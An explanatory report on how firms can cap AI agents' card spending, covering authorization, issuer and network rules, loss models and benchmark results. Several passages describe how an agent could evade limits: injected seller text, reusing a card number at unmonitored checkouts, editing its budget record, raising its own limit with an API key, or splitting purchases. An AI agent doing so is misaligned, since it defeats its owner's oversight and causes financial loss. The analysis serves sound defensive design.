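# Spending limits for AI agents enforced at the moment of payment

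## How a purchase is approved, recorded and checked

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, without a person performing each step. Some agents can now pay for things as part of the task, usually with a card number their owner has given them. The owner can control this spending in two ways. One is to have a bank or card company refuse a purchase that breaks a rule, such as a monthly budget, when the agent tries to pay. The other is to let purchases go through and compare the card statement with the receipts afterwards to find bad ones.

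Suppose an agent buys data and software for a small firm, and a typical purchase costs about $20. The firm has set a budget of $1,000 a month, enough for about 50 purchases, but the agent's card has a credit line of $50,000, enough for about 2,500. The agent works at all hours, and nobody at the firm checks each purchase as it happens.

Agents have held cards for only a short time. In April 2025 Visa announced that it would connect agents to its card network, with a budget set by the user. Its product chief complained that until then agents had found the goods and told the user to go and buy them, according to ABC News' *Visa wants to give artificial intelligence 'agents' your credit card*. BGR's *AI Agents Like ChatGPT Will Soon Shop For You* reports that Mastercard had announced a similar programme a day earlier. Card products followed in 2026. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay*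 announced single-use card numbers for agents from the payments company Stripe, with a person still approving each request. Mercury, which provides business bank accounts, describes in *Agent cards* a card whose number an agent can fetch and use at checkout with no person involved.

### From checkout to the accounts

Suppose the agent finds a $20 dataset on the third of the month. The agent and any software the firm has put around it can still drop the purchase before payment. Both have access to the task, the item and the reason for buying it.

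The agent enters its card number at the merchant's checkout. The merchant sends a payment request to its own bank, the acquirer. The acquirer passes the request to the card network, a company such as Visa or Mastercard that carries messages between banks. The network passes it to the issuer, the bank or card company that provided the firm's card. The answer then goes back to the merchant. The U.S. Treasury's *How CAS Works* describes the same round trip for card payments to federal agencies. The merchant knows what it is selling and can refuse the sale, but it doesn't know the firm's budget. Automatic fraud checks at several points along the route can also stop the request.

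Authorization is the issuer's approval or refusal of a purchase. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013) records how Mastercard officials explained the process to US central bank analysts. The checks establish that the card is valid and that the account is open, in good standing and has enough buying power for the purchase. The process takes seconds, and Mastercard reported an average network response time of 130 milliseconds.

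The issuer can apply the firm's own rules at the same moment, but it has little information about the purchase. The sample request in Stripe's *Issuing for agents* contains the amount and the merchant's name, type of business and location. It also contains labels that the firm attached to the card in advance, such as the agent's name and an order number, but no list of goods. The issuer can therefore tell that the firm's agent wants to pay $20 to a particular data seller in San Francisco, but not that the agent bought the same dataset last week.

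If the issuer approves the purchase, it places a hold on the money. As Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* explains, Stripe deducts the amount from the business's balance and holds it until the merchant collects it, the merchant cancels, or the authorization expires. A hold is one form of reservation, which means setting money aside before a payment so that no other payment can use it. On the agent's card, the hold reduces the available credit from $50,000 to $49,980.

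The merchant collects the money by sending a second message, the capture. Merchants usually store their approved sales and send them to the acquirer in a batch, at least once a day. The acquirer enters them into the network, which sorts them by issuer. Until then the merchant can still cancel the sale, but the issuer has little freedom to refuse it. Herbst-Murphy notes that under Mastercard's rules, the issuer must honour the transaction if the merchant and the acquirer meet the network's deadlines. It must honour a late one too if the cardholder's account is still open and in good standing. Stripe tells its customers that captures on authorizations it has already approved "always succeed". So if someone at the firm freezes the card an hour after the purchase, the freeze stops the agent's next purchase but not this one. The captured amount can also differ from the authorized amount.

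Settlement, the movement of money between the banks, usually follows one or two days after authorization. The network adds up everything that each bank owes and is owed, and transfers a single net sum for each. Nobody judges an individual $20 purchase at this stage. The issuer matches the incoming record to its authorization, releases the hold and posts the charge to the firm's account. (In the United States a purchase with a PIN works differently, since one message both authorizes and clears it, but an agent buying online normally enters no PIN.)

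The charge then appears on the monthly statement, with a description that the issuer takes from the network's records. After the month ends, a bookkeeper reconciles the statement by comparing it with receipts and the firm's own accounts. The bookkeeper has far more information than the issuer had, with the receipt, the agent's record of its task, and all the month's other purchases side by side, so the duplicate dataset is now easy to see. But the merchant has had the money for almost four weeks. The bookkeeper can ask for a refund, dispute the charge where the rules allow it, or freeze the card to prevent further purchases.

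An audit comes later still. The auditor typically examines a selection of charges and checks that the firm did its reconciliations properly. The auditor may have more complete records than anyone else in the chain and can recommend a different rule for next year, but the $20 has already been spent.

### Controls before and after payment

Accountants call the issuer's check a preventive control and the bookkeeper's a detective control. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO's) rules for federal managers, defines a preventive control as one meant to avoid an unintended event before it occurs, and a detective control as one meant to discover and correct the event afterwards. How well a detective control works therefore depends on how soon someone acts on what it finds. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls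 first because they generally use resources most efficiently and generally work well against fraud and improper payments. This is professional guidance, and GAO does not give a measured saving.

Comparing an agent's total spending with its limit can be a preventive or a detective control, depending on when it is done. The control is preventive if the issuer adds up the spending before it approves the 51st purchase, and refuses because the total would exceed $1,000. A bookkeeper who does the same addition on the first of the next month is using a detective control.

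Limits on amounts differ mainly in how much information the issuer has to store. A per-purchase limit caps the cost of a single purchase, so the issuer can check it using only the current request. A $25 limit on the agent's card would block a $400 software licence, but it would allow all 2,500 purchases of $20 that fit within the credit line.

A cumulative limit caps the agent's total spending over a period or a task, so enforcing it requires a running total. That total needs to include purchases that the issuer has authorized but the merchant has not yet captured. Otherwise, an agent with a $1,000 limit could quickly spend that amount several times before the first charges posted. Stripe counts both captures and outstanding authorizations.

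A velocity limit caps the number of purchases or the amount spent within a set time. *Virtual cards for AI agents* (2026), a guide from Ramp, which sells such cards, includes it among the checks at authorization. A cap of five purchases an hour would limit the example agent to $100 an hour at its usual prices, so the agent would take ten hours to use up the monthly budget. That gives someone a chance to notice.

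Other rules concern the merchant. A merchant category code is a four-digit number for the type of goods or services a merchant provides, and Visa notes that card companies use these codes to classify and restrict transactions. The firm could ask its issuer to allow only software and information sellers. But a shop that sells both software and games consoles may have one code for everything, because the code is assigned to the merchant. An international standard defines the codes, but each acquirer can categorize merchants differently, according to Fiserv's *Merchants Category Codes*. Category rules can also block legitimate purchases. Ramp's *Agent cards* includes code 4816, for computer network and information services, in its list of blocked categories, and some of the sellers that a data-buying agent needs could well fall under it.

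A virtual card is a card number with no physical card. The firm can restrict each one to a single agent or merchant, a set amount or a set period, and can cancel it without affecting its other cards. If the example firm ran three agents on one card number, it could not cancel the card to stop one agent's payments without stopping all three agents' payments.

A card lock stops all new purchases. At Wise, a payments company, the owner can reactivate a frozen card, but a blocked card is permanently unusable. Some locks are automatic. FinTech Global's *Mercury puts AI agents on the company spending line* describes how Mercury's spending product can freeze a card over a missing receipt, preventing further purchases until someone supplies the receipt.

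### Where a limit can sit

The firm can set its $1,000 budget in the agent's instructions, in software around the agent, or with the payment provider. The choice greatly affects how well the budget protects the firm.

A budget in the agent's instructions is a sentence such as "spend no more than $1,000 a month", which the model reads along with everything else that bears on the task. The model may comply nearly all the time, but it has to keep an accurate count over dozens of purchases, perhaps across separate sessions, and a seller's web page may contain text that leads it to exceed the budget. If it does, nothing outside the model refuses the payment.

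Software around the agent can do better by holding the card number, adding up the purchases and withholding the number once the total reaches $1,000. This works without the model's cooperation, but its reliability depends on what the agent can access. Once the agent has seen a reusable card number, it can enter that number at a checkout the software does not monitor. Mercury warns its customers that after an agent has fetched a card's details, those details are stored wherever the agent runs. If the agent can write to the files on that machine, it may also be able to change the software's record of the budget.

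Card purchases ordinarily have to go through the payment provider, so when a limit is set there, the issuer checks each request against it regardless of how the agent reached the checkout or what it read on the way. But the agent may be able to change the limit. Stripe lets a business change a card's monthly limit, or create a new card, with a single command sent under the business's secret key. An agent with that key could raise its own limit or create a second card for itself.

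Mercury built its agent cards to close this gap. Only a person using its app can create an agent card, change its limit or unfreeze it, and the agent can fetch details only for the agent cards a person has given it. Wirex, another payments company, also bars its agent from changing the spending rules on its card, according to The Paypers' *Wirex launches Navoka AI payments agent*. The principle is much older than AI agents. GAO calls it segregation of duties, which means that different people should authorize, record and review transactions so that no one person controls all the key parts of a transaction.

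A limit counts as enforced only if every payment the agent can make has to pass it and the agent can't change it or get around it. The test is this strict because a spending limit matters most when the agent has already gone wrong, whether through a programming error, a misreading of its task or manipulation by a stranger. A limit that works only while the agent behaves properly is likely to fail in those cases.

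A firm's exposure is the most it can lose before spending is stopped, and only enforced limits reduce it. If a $1,000 budget exists only in the agent's instructions and the card has a $50,000 credit line, the firm's exposure on the card is $50,000, because the credit line is the only total the issuer checks. If the issuer enforces a monthly limit of $1,000 that only a person can raise, the exposure for that month is about $1,000.

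## Theory: losses under a spending limit and under later review

How much the example firm can lose depends on how fast its agent buys things and how long someone takes to notice a problem. Suppose the agent starts making wrong purchases at a rate of r an hour, each at price p. Let D be the detection delay, the number of hours between the first wrong purchase and the moment someone freezes the card. If the firm relies on later review alone, the agent spends r × p dollars an hour until the freeze, or until it reaches the credit line C. The firm's exposure is

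min(C, r × p × D).

Suppose the issuer also enforces a cumulative limit of B dollars per budget period. Until someone notices the fault, the agent can spend about B in each period, plus any overshoot if the issuer's running total lags behind the purchases. If the fault overlaps n periods, the exposure is about n × B, unless the earlier formula gives a smaller figure.

The agent's speed affects r × p × D but not n × B. An agent that buys ten times as fast uses up its budget in a tenth of the time, but it still can't spend more than the budget.

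### Slow errors and fast errors

An employee who misunderstands a policy and makes two wrong $20 purchases a day would cost the firm $1,200 over 30 days. If the employee's card had a $1,000 monthly limit and no other purchases on it, the issuer would start refusing purchases on day 26, and the firm would save $200. But if the errors began in the middle of a calendar month, about $600 would fall in each month, so neither month's total would reach the limit and the firm would save nothing.

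An agent stuck in a loop might make a wrong $20 purchase every 10 seconds, which adds up to $7,200 an hour. It uses the $1,000 budget in 8 minutes 20 seconds and would exhaust the $50,000 credit line in just under seven hours, for example between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m.

The table shows the firm's maximum loss in each case, assuming the fault falls within one budget month and someone freezes the card as soon as a check takes place.

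| Control | Employee, two wrong purchases a day | Agent, one wrong purchase every 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly alerts | $20 | $7,200 |
| Daily review | $40 | $50,000 |
| Monthly review | $1,200 | $50,000 |
| Monthly review and an enforced $1,000 limit | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Daily review does far better than the limit for the employee, but for the agent it is no better than monthly review, because the loop exhausts the credit line 17 hours before the reviewer looks. If the credit line didn't cap the loss, a day of the loop would cost $172,800. Hourly alerts reduce the loss, but if the loop starts at a random moment between two checks, the average loss is still $3,600, more than three times the budget.

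Losses can exceed both caps because both refill. A credit line refills when the firm pays its bill, so a firm that pays automatically could lose more than $50,000 over several months. A budget refills each month, so an agent that goes wrong ten minutes before midnight on the last day can spend $1,000 before midnight and another $1,000 soon after. A month is also an optimistic estimate of the delay under monthly review, since it assumes that the bookkeeper catches the fault at the first opportunity, and frauds by people often run for longer.

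### Preventing harm and penalizing it

Economists have studied a more general form of this choice. A government can control a danger in advance, for example by requiring sprinklers in hotels, or it can let people act and make them pay for any harm. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) identifies four factors that determine which is better: how much the authority knows about the danger compared with the people who create it, whether those people could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to administer.

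A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts most of this into mathematics. A party spends x on care, which lowers the chance a(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes x + a(x) × h. But a party that faces only the threat of a lawsuit minimizes

x + a(x) × q × min(h, y),

where q is the chance that someone sues and y is the party's assets. If q is below 1, or y is too small to cover the harm, the party takes too little care. Regulation avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the party stands to lose. Its weakness is ignorance. The regulator in the model can't tell how much harm each party would do, so it sets one standard to suit the average, and this is too strict for safe parties and too lax for dangerous ones.

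An AI agent owns nothing, so its y is zero. The last term of the formula disappears, and the threat of paying for harm gives the agent no reason to take care. Raising the penalty doesn't help. If the authorities catch one offender in four, a fine of four times the harm can restore the incentive, but only if the offender can pay it. A bookkeeper who finds a bad purchase may well correct the fault by changing the agent's instructions for next month, but the prospect of that correction doesn't restrain the agent this month. *Agent Contracts* (2026), which proposes formal resource limits for agents, accepts this and has software halt an agent at its limit. Accountability then attaches to how the controlling system allocated the budget.

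A polluter might escape a lawsuit, but the firm that owns the agent can't escape the loss, because the bill comes to the firm and it normally has assets to pay with. The firm therefore has good reason to take care, and setting a limit takes little effort.

That reasoning weakens when someone else bears the loss. A firm that can't pay all of a $50,000 bill leaves the rest with the issuer. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) defines as lacking the assets to compensate victims fully. The issuer protects itself by keeping the credit line low, but it bases that line on what the firm can repay, which may be far more than the agent needs. Inside the firm, the employee who runs the agent may not bear the loss either. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility of holding those who design, deploy and supervise agents liable, which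 would make more people's assets available to cover the loss.

What the issuer and the firm know favors a spending limit in some ways and later review in others. Shavell (2003) argues in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* that the less an authority knows compared with the people it controls, the stronger the case for waiting until after the act or the harm to intervene. The issuer can see the agent's total card spending but not whether the firm needs a dataset, so it can enforce a total better than it can judge a purchase. The firm knows its own agents and can give each one a different limit, which avoids much of the problem of uniform standards. But when it sets a limit, it can't know which purchases next month will be worth making.

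Cost is mostly a reason to prefer the limit. Shavell notes that a fence around a reservoir may be much cheaper than catching and punishing polluters, but that putting a police officer in every car to prevent bad driving would be absurdly expensive. The issuer already processes every card request, so comparing the total with a limit should be cheap, like the fence. Having a person approve each purchase is closer to the police officer, especially when purchases are small. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) put the cost of a human review at $1, 143 times the median payment of $0.007 that they measured on a system for tiny agent payments. They calculate that checking payments for fraud, with human review of the suspicious ones, breaks even when the median payment is around $0.05. A $1 review adds 5% to the cost of a $20 purchase. The firm could afford that for 50 purchases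 a month, but a reviewer facing the looping agent would have ten seconds for each purchase.

In Shavell's model, using both regulation and liability is usually best, and the threat of liability allows a looser regulatory standard. His numerical example has parties who might each do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best standard requires $86.12 of spending on care. If the parties have assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of facing a lawsuit, the best standard falls to $70, because most of them will take more care than it requires anyway. With assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance, liability is too weak to add anything, and the best standard is again $86.12. By analogy, a firm can set a higher limit on a card if the person in charge of the agent checks its spending often and answers for the result. If the checks are rare or nobody answers for the result, the limit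 has to be as tight as it would be with no review.

Some direct evidence on checking first versus suing later comes from American health care. Eliason, League and colleagues (2025), in *Ambulance Taxis*, studied the $7.7 billion that Medicare, the public insurer for older people, spent between 2003 and 2017 on regular ambulance rides to and from dialysis. Many of the patients didn't qualify for an ambulance. The government tried civil suits and criminal prosecutions, and in some places it later required approval before the rides. After the approval requirement began, spending fell by about two-thirds almost immediately, according to a summary of the study in Microeconomic Insights. Criminal prosecutions reduced spending modestly, and civil suits had no measurable effect. An earlier version, Eliason, League and colleagues (2021), reports that patients' health didn't change, which suggests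 that the requirement blocked few rides that patients needed.

This is good evidence that advance checks can work better than later penalties, even against companies that penalties can hurt. It is weaker evidence for a spending limit, because Medicare judged whether each patient needed the rides, while a card issuer adds up dollars.

### What a reviewer can find within the budget

Much bad spending falls well below any limit. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 AI models small budgets to buy data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. (The researchers work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway that the models used.) In 108 encounters, sellers asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, and the agents did so in 52.

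In one task, two agents each had a budget of $0.024 and had spent $0.012 when a seller asked them to pay again for the same company filing. One agent paid another $0.001, finished at $0.013, and failed the task. The other refused, bought the filing from a different seller for $0.010, and passed the task after spending $0.022 in total. Both stayed under budget, but the agent that paid twice spent less, so a budget tight enough to stop the duplicate payment would also have stopped the good purchase.

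Chen and colleagues estimate total waste at $21.0 to $70.8 per $100, depending on the model. These figures include the cost of running the models as well as the price of the data, and they count part of the cost of every imperfect research answer as waste. For the best model, over $19 of the $21 was the cost of running the model on research questions. Little of that would appear as a payment to a seller.

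If 20% of the example agent's budget goes on useless purchases, the firm loses $200 a month. The $1,000 limit doesn't prevent this, and lowering it to $800 wouldn't either, because the issuer would then refuse whichever purchases came last in the month, good or bad. A bookkeeper with the receipts could find the useless purchases and change the agent's instructions. The savings would take about 20 years to equal the $49,000 that the limit saves in a single runaway month, when the agent goes wrong badly enough to spend everything it can.

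A reviewer can also see patterns across purchases. An agent could get around a $25 per-purchase limit by paying for a $400 licence in 20 instalments of $20, each of which looks normal. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent payments over blockchains, describes this as a general weakness of rules that judge payments one at a time, because repetition, splitting and timing can take the total past what the owner intended. The survey also describes a weakness in later review. The payment record proves that money moved but not why, so an investigator has to reconstruct the cause from whatever other records exist. The bookkeeper's advantage therefore depends on the firm keeping the agent's logs.

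Later review also never turns down a good purchase, and whether that matters much depends on how often a limit does.

### The cost of refusing good purchases

Let k be the cost to the firm when the issuer refuses a good purchase. It includes the value of the item above its price, the delay to the task and the staff time spent sorting things out. Let f be the chance that a given month is a runaway month. Raising the limit by one purchase increases the loss in a runaway month by p, so the expected cost is f × p. It saves k in any month when the agent has a good use for the extra purchase. If the chance of that is u, the firm should raise the limit as long as

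u × k > f × p.

Suppose the agent normally needs 50 purchases a month but needs 70 in one month out of six. Each refusal costs the firm $30, and the agent runs away in one month out of 100. Raising the limit from 50 purchases to 51 saves an expected $5 a month and costs an expected $0.20. Each further increase of one purchase, up to 70, has the same expected saving and cost. With monthly review in every case, the monthly costs are roughly as follows:

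| Monthly limit | Expected runaway loss | Expected cost of refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10 | $100 | $110 |
| $1,400 | $14 | $0 | $14 |
| None, only the $50,000 credit line | $500 | $0 | $500 |

Compared with a $1,400 limit, the $1,000 limit costs $100 more in refusals and saves $4 in runaway losses. It would be the better choice only if the agent ran away in more than a quarter of months. It is still much better than no limit, and would be worse only if runaways happened less than about once in 41 years. The inputs are invented, and a firm with a very reliable agent or very expensive delays would get different answers. For example, if a missing $20 dataset held up a $2,000 report, a tight limit could easily cost more than having none. The firm can reduce k by having someone available to raise the limit quickly, which lets it set a tighter one.

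Companies face much the same problem when they give budgets to managers. *The Capital Budgeting Process* (Harris and Raviv, 1996) shows that when managers know things that headquarters doesn't, budgeting can lead a firm to invest too little when capital is productive and too much when it isn't. A fixed card limit similarly blocks good purchases in a busy month and leaves room for waste in a quiet one. In *Capital Budgeting and Delegation* (Harris and Raviv, 1998), headquarters delegates more spending decisions as investigating them becomes more expensive.

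*Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) derives the best arrangement between a manager who likes to spend and a headquarters that can audit projects at a cost. Under certain conditions, headquarters should give the manager a spending account and top it up over time. In an earlier draft, *Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets* (Malenko, 2011), the manager pays for projects below a size threshold from this account without asking. For an agent's payment card, the equivalent is a cumulative limit for small purchases and a person's approval for large ones. The comparison is loose, because Malenko's manager responds to incentives, while an agent may overspend by mistake.

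Rules meant to judge the quality of a purchase can cost much more than a limit on total spending. Srivastava and Paul tested a set of fraud detectors on synthetic payments modelled on real ones. When they set the detectors to flag no more than about 10% of honest activity, the detectors caught only 3% of cases of a genuine seller overcharging, because honest prices also vary. Catching more would have required refusing roughly a fifth of legitimate payments. For the example firm, that is 10 refusals a month, which would cost $300 at $30 each. The firm would lose the same amount if every seller overcharged it by 30% on every purchase.

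### How quickly monitoring has to work

Automated monitoring tries to stop a run of bad purchases without a fixed limit. Software watches payments as they happen and freezes the card or alerts someone when they look wrong. Shavell distinguishes between intervening before an act, after the act but before any harm, and after the harm. Monitoring comes too late to stop a single bad purchase, because the issuer has already committed the money, but in a run of 2,500 it can act after the first few and prevent the rest. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, makes the same distinction between software that pauses an agent after it has spent the money and a payment gateway that refuses further requests once the agent's wallet is empty.

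To match a limit of B, monitoring has to stop the agent within

B ÷ (r × p)

hours of the first wrong purchase. For the looping agent this is $1,000 ÷ $7,200, or 8 minutes 20 seconds. The time has to cover noticing the problem, deciding what to do and freezing the card. If the agent had already spent $600 of its budget on good purchases, the limit would allow only $400 more, and monitoring would have to work in 3 minutes 20 seconds. At one purchase a second, it would have 50 seconds to match the full budget. A person who gets an alert on their phone will probably miss all of these deadlines at night and many of them during the day. Automated trading has already shown how much a fault can cost before people work out what is happening, as at Knight Capital in 2012.

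Software that freezes the card by itself can be fast enough. If it acts within a minute, the looping agent makes six purchases and the firm loses $120, far less than under the limit. But the software has to recognize the fault. If it misses, and the firm has no limit and reviews spending monthly, the loss is $50,000. Let m be the chance that the software catches the fault. The expected loss is

m × $120 + (1 − m) × $50,000,

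which falls to $1,000 only when m is about 98%.

Whether monitoring can reach 98% depends on the fault. Srivastava and Paul's detectors flagged 99% of sessions in which an agent accidentally paid twice, but only 11% of sessions with abnormally rapid payments. The second figure comes from just 37 sessions, and a long loop would give the software more chances to detect the fault. The expected loss is $619 at a 99% detection rate and about $44,500 at 11%. If the issuer also enforces the $1,000 limit, these losses fall to about $129 and $903. The limit reduces the expected loss most when monitoring is poor, and good monitoring still saves most of the budget.

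The same detectors also raised false alarms in 6.5% of clean sessions, so a firm that froze the card at every alarm would interrupt about one clean session in 15.

A velocity limit makes the deadline easier to meet. Under a cap of five purchases an hour, monitoring would have ten hours instead of 8 minutes 20 seconds. The cap doesn't replace the budget, though, because with only the cap and monthly review, the agent would still use up the $50,000 credit line in 500 hours, or about three weeks.

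## Card documentation: rules checked before a purchase is approved

A $1,000 limit protects the firm only if the card issuer checks each purchase against it before approving the purchase. Card companies publish technical documentation on these checks because their business customers have to write software that works with them. The documentation is good evidence of what each rule is meant to do, but weaker evidence of how reliably the rule works, since the companies write it themselves and publish few failure rates.

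### The order of the checks

If the firm's agent tries to buy a $20 dataset with a Stripe card, Stripe first checks that the balance behind the card covers the purchase, that the card is active, and that the firm's spending rules allow it. If any check fails, Stripe refuses the purchase immediately. For a firm that funds its cards in advance, the balance also limits spending. If the balance is $2,000, Stripe won't approve more than $2,000 of purchases until someone adds money.

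The firm can also write its own blocking conditions, using fraud scores, merchant details and counts of recent purchases. Stripe's *Issuing authorization rules* explains that Stripe checks these conditions before it contacts the firm.

If the purchase passes, Stripe sends the details to a server the firm runs, which can approve or refuse it. If the server doesn't answer within two seconds, Stripe applies a default the firm chose in advance. If the firm has no such server, Stripe approves the purchase.

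Software can look up an order in a database within two seconds, but a person can't read an alert and decide that quickly, so a firm that wants a person's approval normally has to get it before the agent reaches the checkout. The alternative is a rule that Stripe calls "block and challenge", under which Stripe refuses the purchase and texts the cardholder. If the cardholder confirms, the agent has to try again, and the purchase can then go through.

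If the firm's server crashes and its default is to approve, every purchase that passes Stripe's earlier checks goes through. A default of refusing blocks good purchases too, but a firm with 50 purchases spread over a month would lose an average of only 0.07 purchases in an hour's outage. At $30 per refusal, that costs about $2, so refusing is the better default for this firm. A business with hundreds of purchases an hour might choose differently.

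Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* describes a fallback called Autopilot, still in public preview, which applies preset rules when a customer's server is down or sends an invalid answer. Stripe warns customers that an approval doesn't prove their server is working, because Autopilot may have issued it. For some customers, the card network can also decide on a purchase if Stripe itself doesn't respond. Stripe tells those customers to treat a network approval as valid even if Stripe declined the same purchase.

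It therefore makes sense to keep the $1,000 budget in Stripe's spending rules, which don't depend on the firm's server, and to use the server for checks that need the firm's own records. This step varies by issuer. Increase's *Real-Time Decisions* describes a similar deadline, and the firm can also approve part of the amount if the merchant supports that. Bridge, whose cards draw on funds held on a blockchain, leaves the step off by default because submitting the blockchain transaction takes too long.

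### What the decision is based on

The table shows the data in sample requests that Stripe publishes for agents' cards.

| Data | Sample value | What the firm's server can check |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $99 | Whether it matches the expected price |
| Merchant | Acme Supplies, San Francisco, US | Whether this is the intended seller |
| Merchant category code | 5045, for computers and software | Whether the type of seller suits the task |
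| Agent label | agent_fulfillment_01 | Which agent is paying |
| Order label | order_8821 | Whether the order exists and is still unpaid |
| Merchant label | supplier_acme | Which seller the firm approved for this card |
| Network risk score | 23, on a scale from 1 to 99 | Whether the purchase looks fraudulent |

None of this identifies the items. The labels partly make up for that, because the server can look up order_8821 in the firm's records to see what the agent was supposed to buy. But the firm attaches the labels to the card, not to each purchase, so if the agent uses one card all month, all 50 purchases arrive with the same order label. The label is useful only if the firm creates a card for each order. Even then, every check would pass if the agent opened a new order for a dataset the firm already owned.

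The issuer can't reliably catch that duplicate from the amount either. Stripe counts a card's requests for the same amount over the past hour, day, week and 30 days. A rule against repeated amounts would block the second $20 payment for the same dataset, but it would also block many legitimate purchases, since the agent usually pays about $20.

Merchant names can be messy too. Stripe converts an entry such as "WAL-MART #4108" into walmart.com so that rules can match it more reliably.

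### Limits on amounts

A firm can set a limit on one card or on a cardholder, the person or business to which Stripe assigns cards. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* explains that a cardholder's limit covers all of that cardholder's cards, and that a card's limit carries over to its replacement. If two limits overlap, the stricter one applies. The firm could therefore give each of three agents a card with a $500 monthly limit and cap their combined spending with a $1,000 limit on the cardholder.

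Stripe also sets two default limits, which a customer can ask Stripe support to remove. No single authorization can exceed $10,000, and a new card with no configured spending limit is capped at $500 a day. The daily cap would stop the looping agent after 25 purchases, or 4 minutes 10 seconds. But the cap resets every day, so the agent could spend $15,000 over 30 days, 15 times its budget.

A firm that sets only a $25 per-purchase limit may be less protected than one that sets no limit. Stripe says its $500 default applies to a card without spending limits, and a per-purchase limit is one kind of spending limit. Setting one would therefore seem to remove the default and leave the card with no cumulative limit. Stripe's example for agents sets both kinds, at $1,000 a month and $100 per purchase. Airwallex, another card provider, requires transaction limits on every card, according to its *Authorization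 controls*.

How a limit's period is measured matters as well as the amount. Stripe's daily and monthly limits reset at midnight UTC (4 p.m. in San Francisco in winter), so a runaway agent could use up one allowance just before then and start on the next just after. *Velocity controls*, from the card-issuing bank Cross River, describes a rolling window that avoids this. At each purchase, the bank adds up spending over the previous 24 hours, so there is no set time when the whole allowance returns.

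Cross River also offers a lifetime limit, which never resets automatically. In its example, a card with limits of $500 a day and $1,000 in total stops working permanently after $1,000. For an agent with a single project, this prevents a fault lasting several months from using up several budgets.

Card companies often call a cumulative limit a velocity control. Highnote's *Configure Velocity Controls*, for example, uses the term for a cap of $1,000 in a calendar week. The running total can lag slightly behind purchases, and a merchant's final charge can push spending past the limit.

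### Rules about merchants, frequency and expiry

A category rule can list what to allow or what to block. For an agent that books travel, Stripe suggests allowing only airlines and hotels, which blocks restaurants and shops without listing them. A list of blocked categories allows everything else. Stripe warns that a spending limit on one category doesn't restrict the others. If a firm limits fast food to $40 a week and sets no other rule, its agent can still spend freely at a jeweller.

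Country rules work the same way. A firm that buys data only from American sellers can allow only the United States, though it will then miss good foreign suppliers. Rules for single merchants are more precise, but Stripe offers its built-in version only in a private preview. Customers outside the preview can have their own server compare the merchant's name with the label on the card.

The effect of a limit on the number of purchases depends on which attempts the issuer counts. Suppose the firm sets Stripe to block a card that has had five transactions in the past hour. Stripe counts transactions "regardless of their authorization status", which implies that refused attempts count too. The looping agent would make five purchases in its first minute, for $100, and its later attempts would keep the card blocked for as long as the loop ran. Cross River counts only approved purchases, and its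 shortest period is a day, so a cap of five purchases would let the loop spend $100 every day. Stripe's method is better at stopping a loop, but it can also block a working agent that retries a failed payment.

Some card providers set such limits themselves. In *Visa USD card risk rules decline reasons*, Luchkovskyi describes a Visa USD card that declines more than two online purchases within five minutes and more than eleven purchases a day without the physical card. The daily limit would hold the example agent to about $220 a day at its usual prices.

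Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls* explains how a firm can have Stripe cancel a virtual card after a set number of payments, such as one for a single-use card. In one scenario, Stripe refuses a $25 purchase for lack of funds, approves one for $10, and then cancels the card. The refusal doesn't count as a payment because no money can move. A test charge of up to $1 that the merchant never collects doesn't count either, but a single-use card permits only one. A single-use card also needs an amount limit, because an agent can make a very large mistake in one purchase.

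Stripe accepts recurring charges on expired cards, so a software subscription that an agent took out can continue until someone cancels the card or deactivates the cardholder. Airwallex lets a firm set start and end dates for a card and rejects authorizations outside them.

### Rules run by the card network

Visa and Mastercard can apply a firm's rules themselves. Visa does this for company cards through Visa B2B Payment Controls, which is separate from Visa Intelligent Commerce, its programme for AI agents. An administrator sets the rules in a portal that connects to Visa's system. VisaNet, Visa's processing network, checks each attempted purchase against the rules and declines it if it breaks one. Otherwise, VisaNet passes the purchase to the issuer, which can still refuse it for its own reasons.

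The network's rules therefore don't depend on the issuer's rule software or the firm's server, and the firm can keep a second limit on the network in case its main one fails. But they cover only Visa card payments that VisaNet processes. The issuer still has to check the balance and run any rule that needs the firm's own records. A small firm usually also needs its issuer to offer the service. Mastercard's *InControlRule Spend Controls* describes similar network rules, each of which approves or declines a purchase.

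Each Visa card can have up to 200 rules, and changes take effect in near real time. Visa explains that an administrator has to send the complete list with every change, because the new list replaces the old one. Sending only a new ban on hotels, for example, would delete the card's $1,000 limit.

Visa has some rules that Stripe's standard spending controls lack. An exact-amount rule could allow a $400 licence and refuse a charge of $410. After the allowed purchase, Visa blocks further purchases on the account unless the merchant cancels the whole payment. A business-hours rule could stop purchases overnight, when an agent stuck in a loop might otherwise keep buying for seven hours before anyone notices. It would also block legitimate overnight purchases, which removes part of the benefit of an agent that can work at any hour.

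Other settings can weaken or end a limit. According to Visa, an administrator can add a tolerance of up to 100%, so a $1,000 limit with a 20% tolerance allows $1,200 of spending. When changing a limit, the administrator can also choose to restart the running total. An agent that had spent $900 of its $1,000 could then spend another $1,000. When a limit with an end date expires, the account becomes open if no other rule applies. In that case, an agent's card with a $1,000 budget for March would have no limit in April, rather than stop working.

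Visa also offers an AI tool that suggests rules from a written description, which a person can review and adjust before approving. Visa doesn't guarantee the suggestions or the controls. It warns in its February 2026 terms that the controls won't work correctly if the payment message has missing or inaccurate data, and it rejects liability for any failure to block a purchase. Companies often write such terms to limit their legal risk, so the terms don't show that failures are common.

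### Automatic locks

The usual triggers for an automatic lock are suspected fraud, unusual spending and overdue paperwork.

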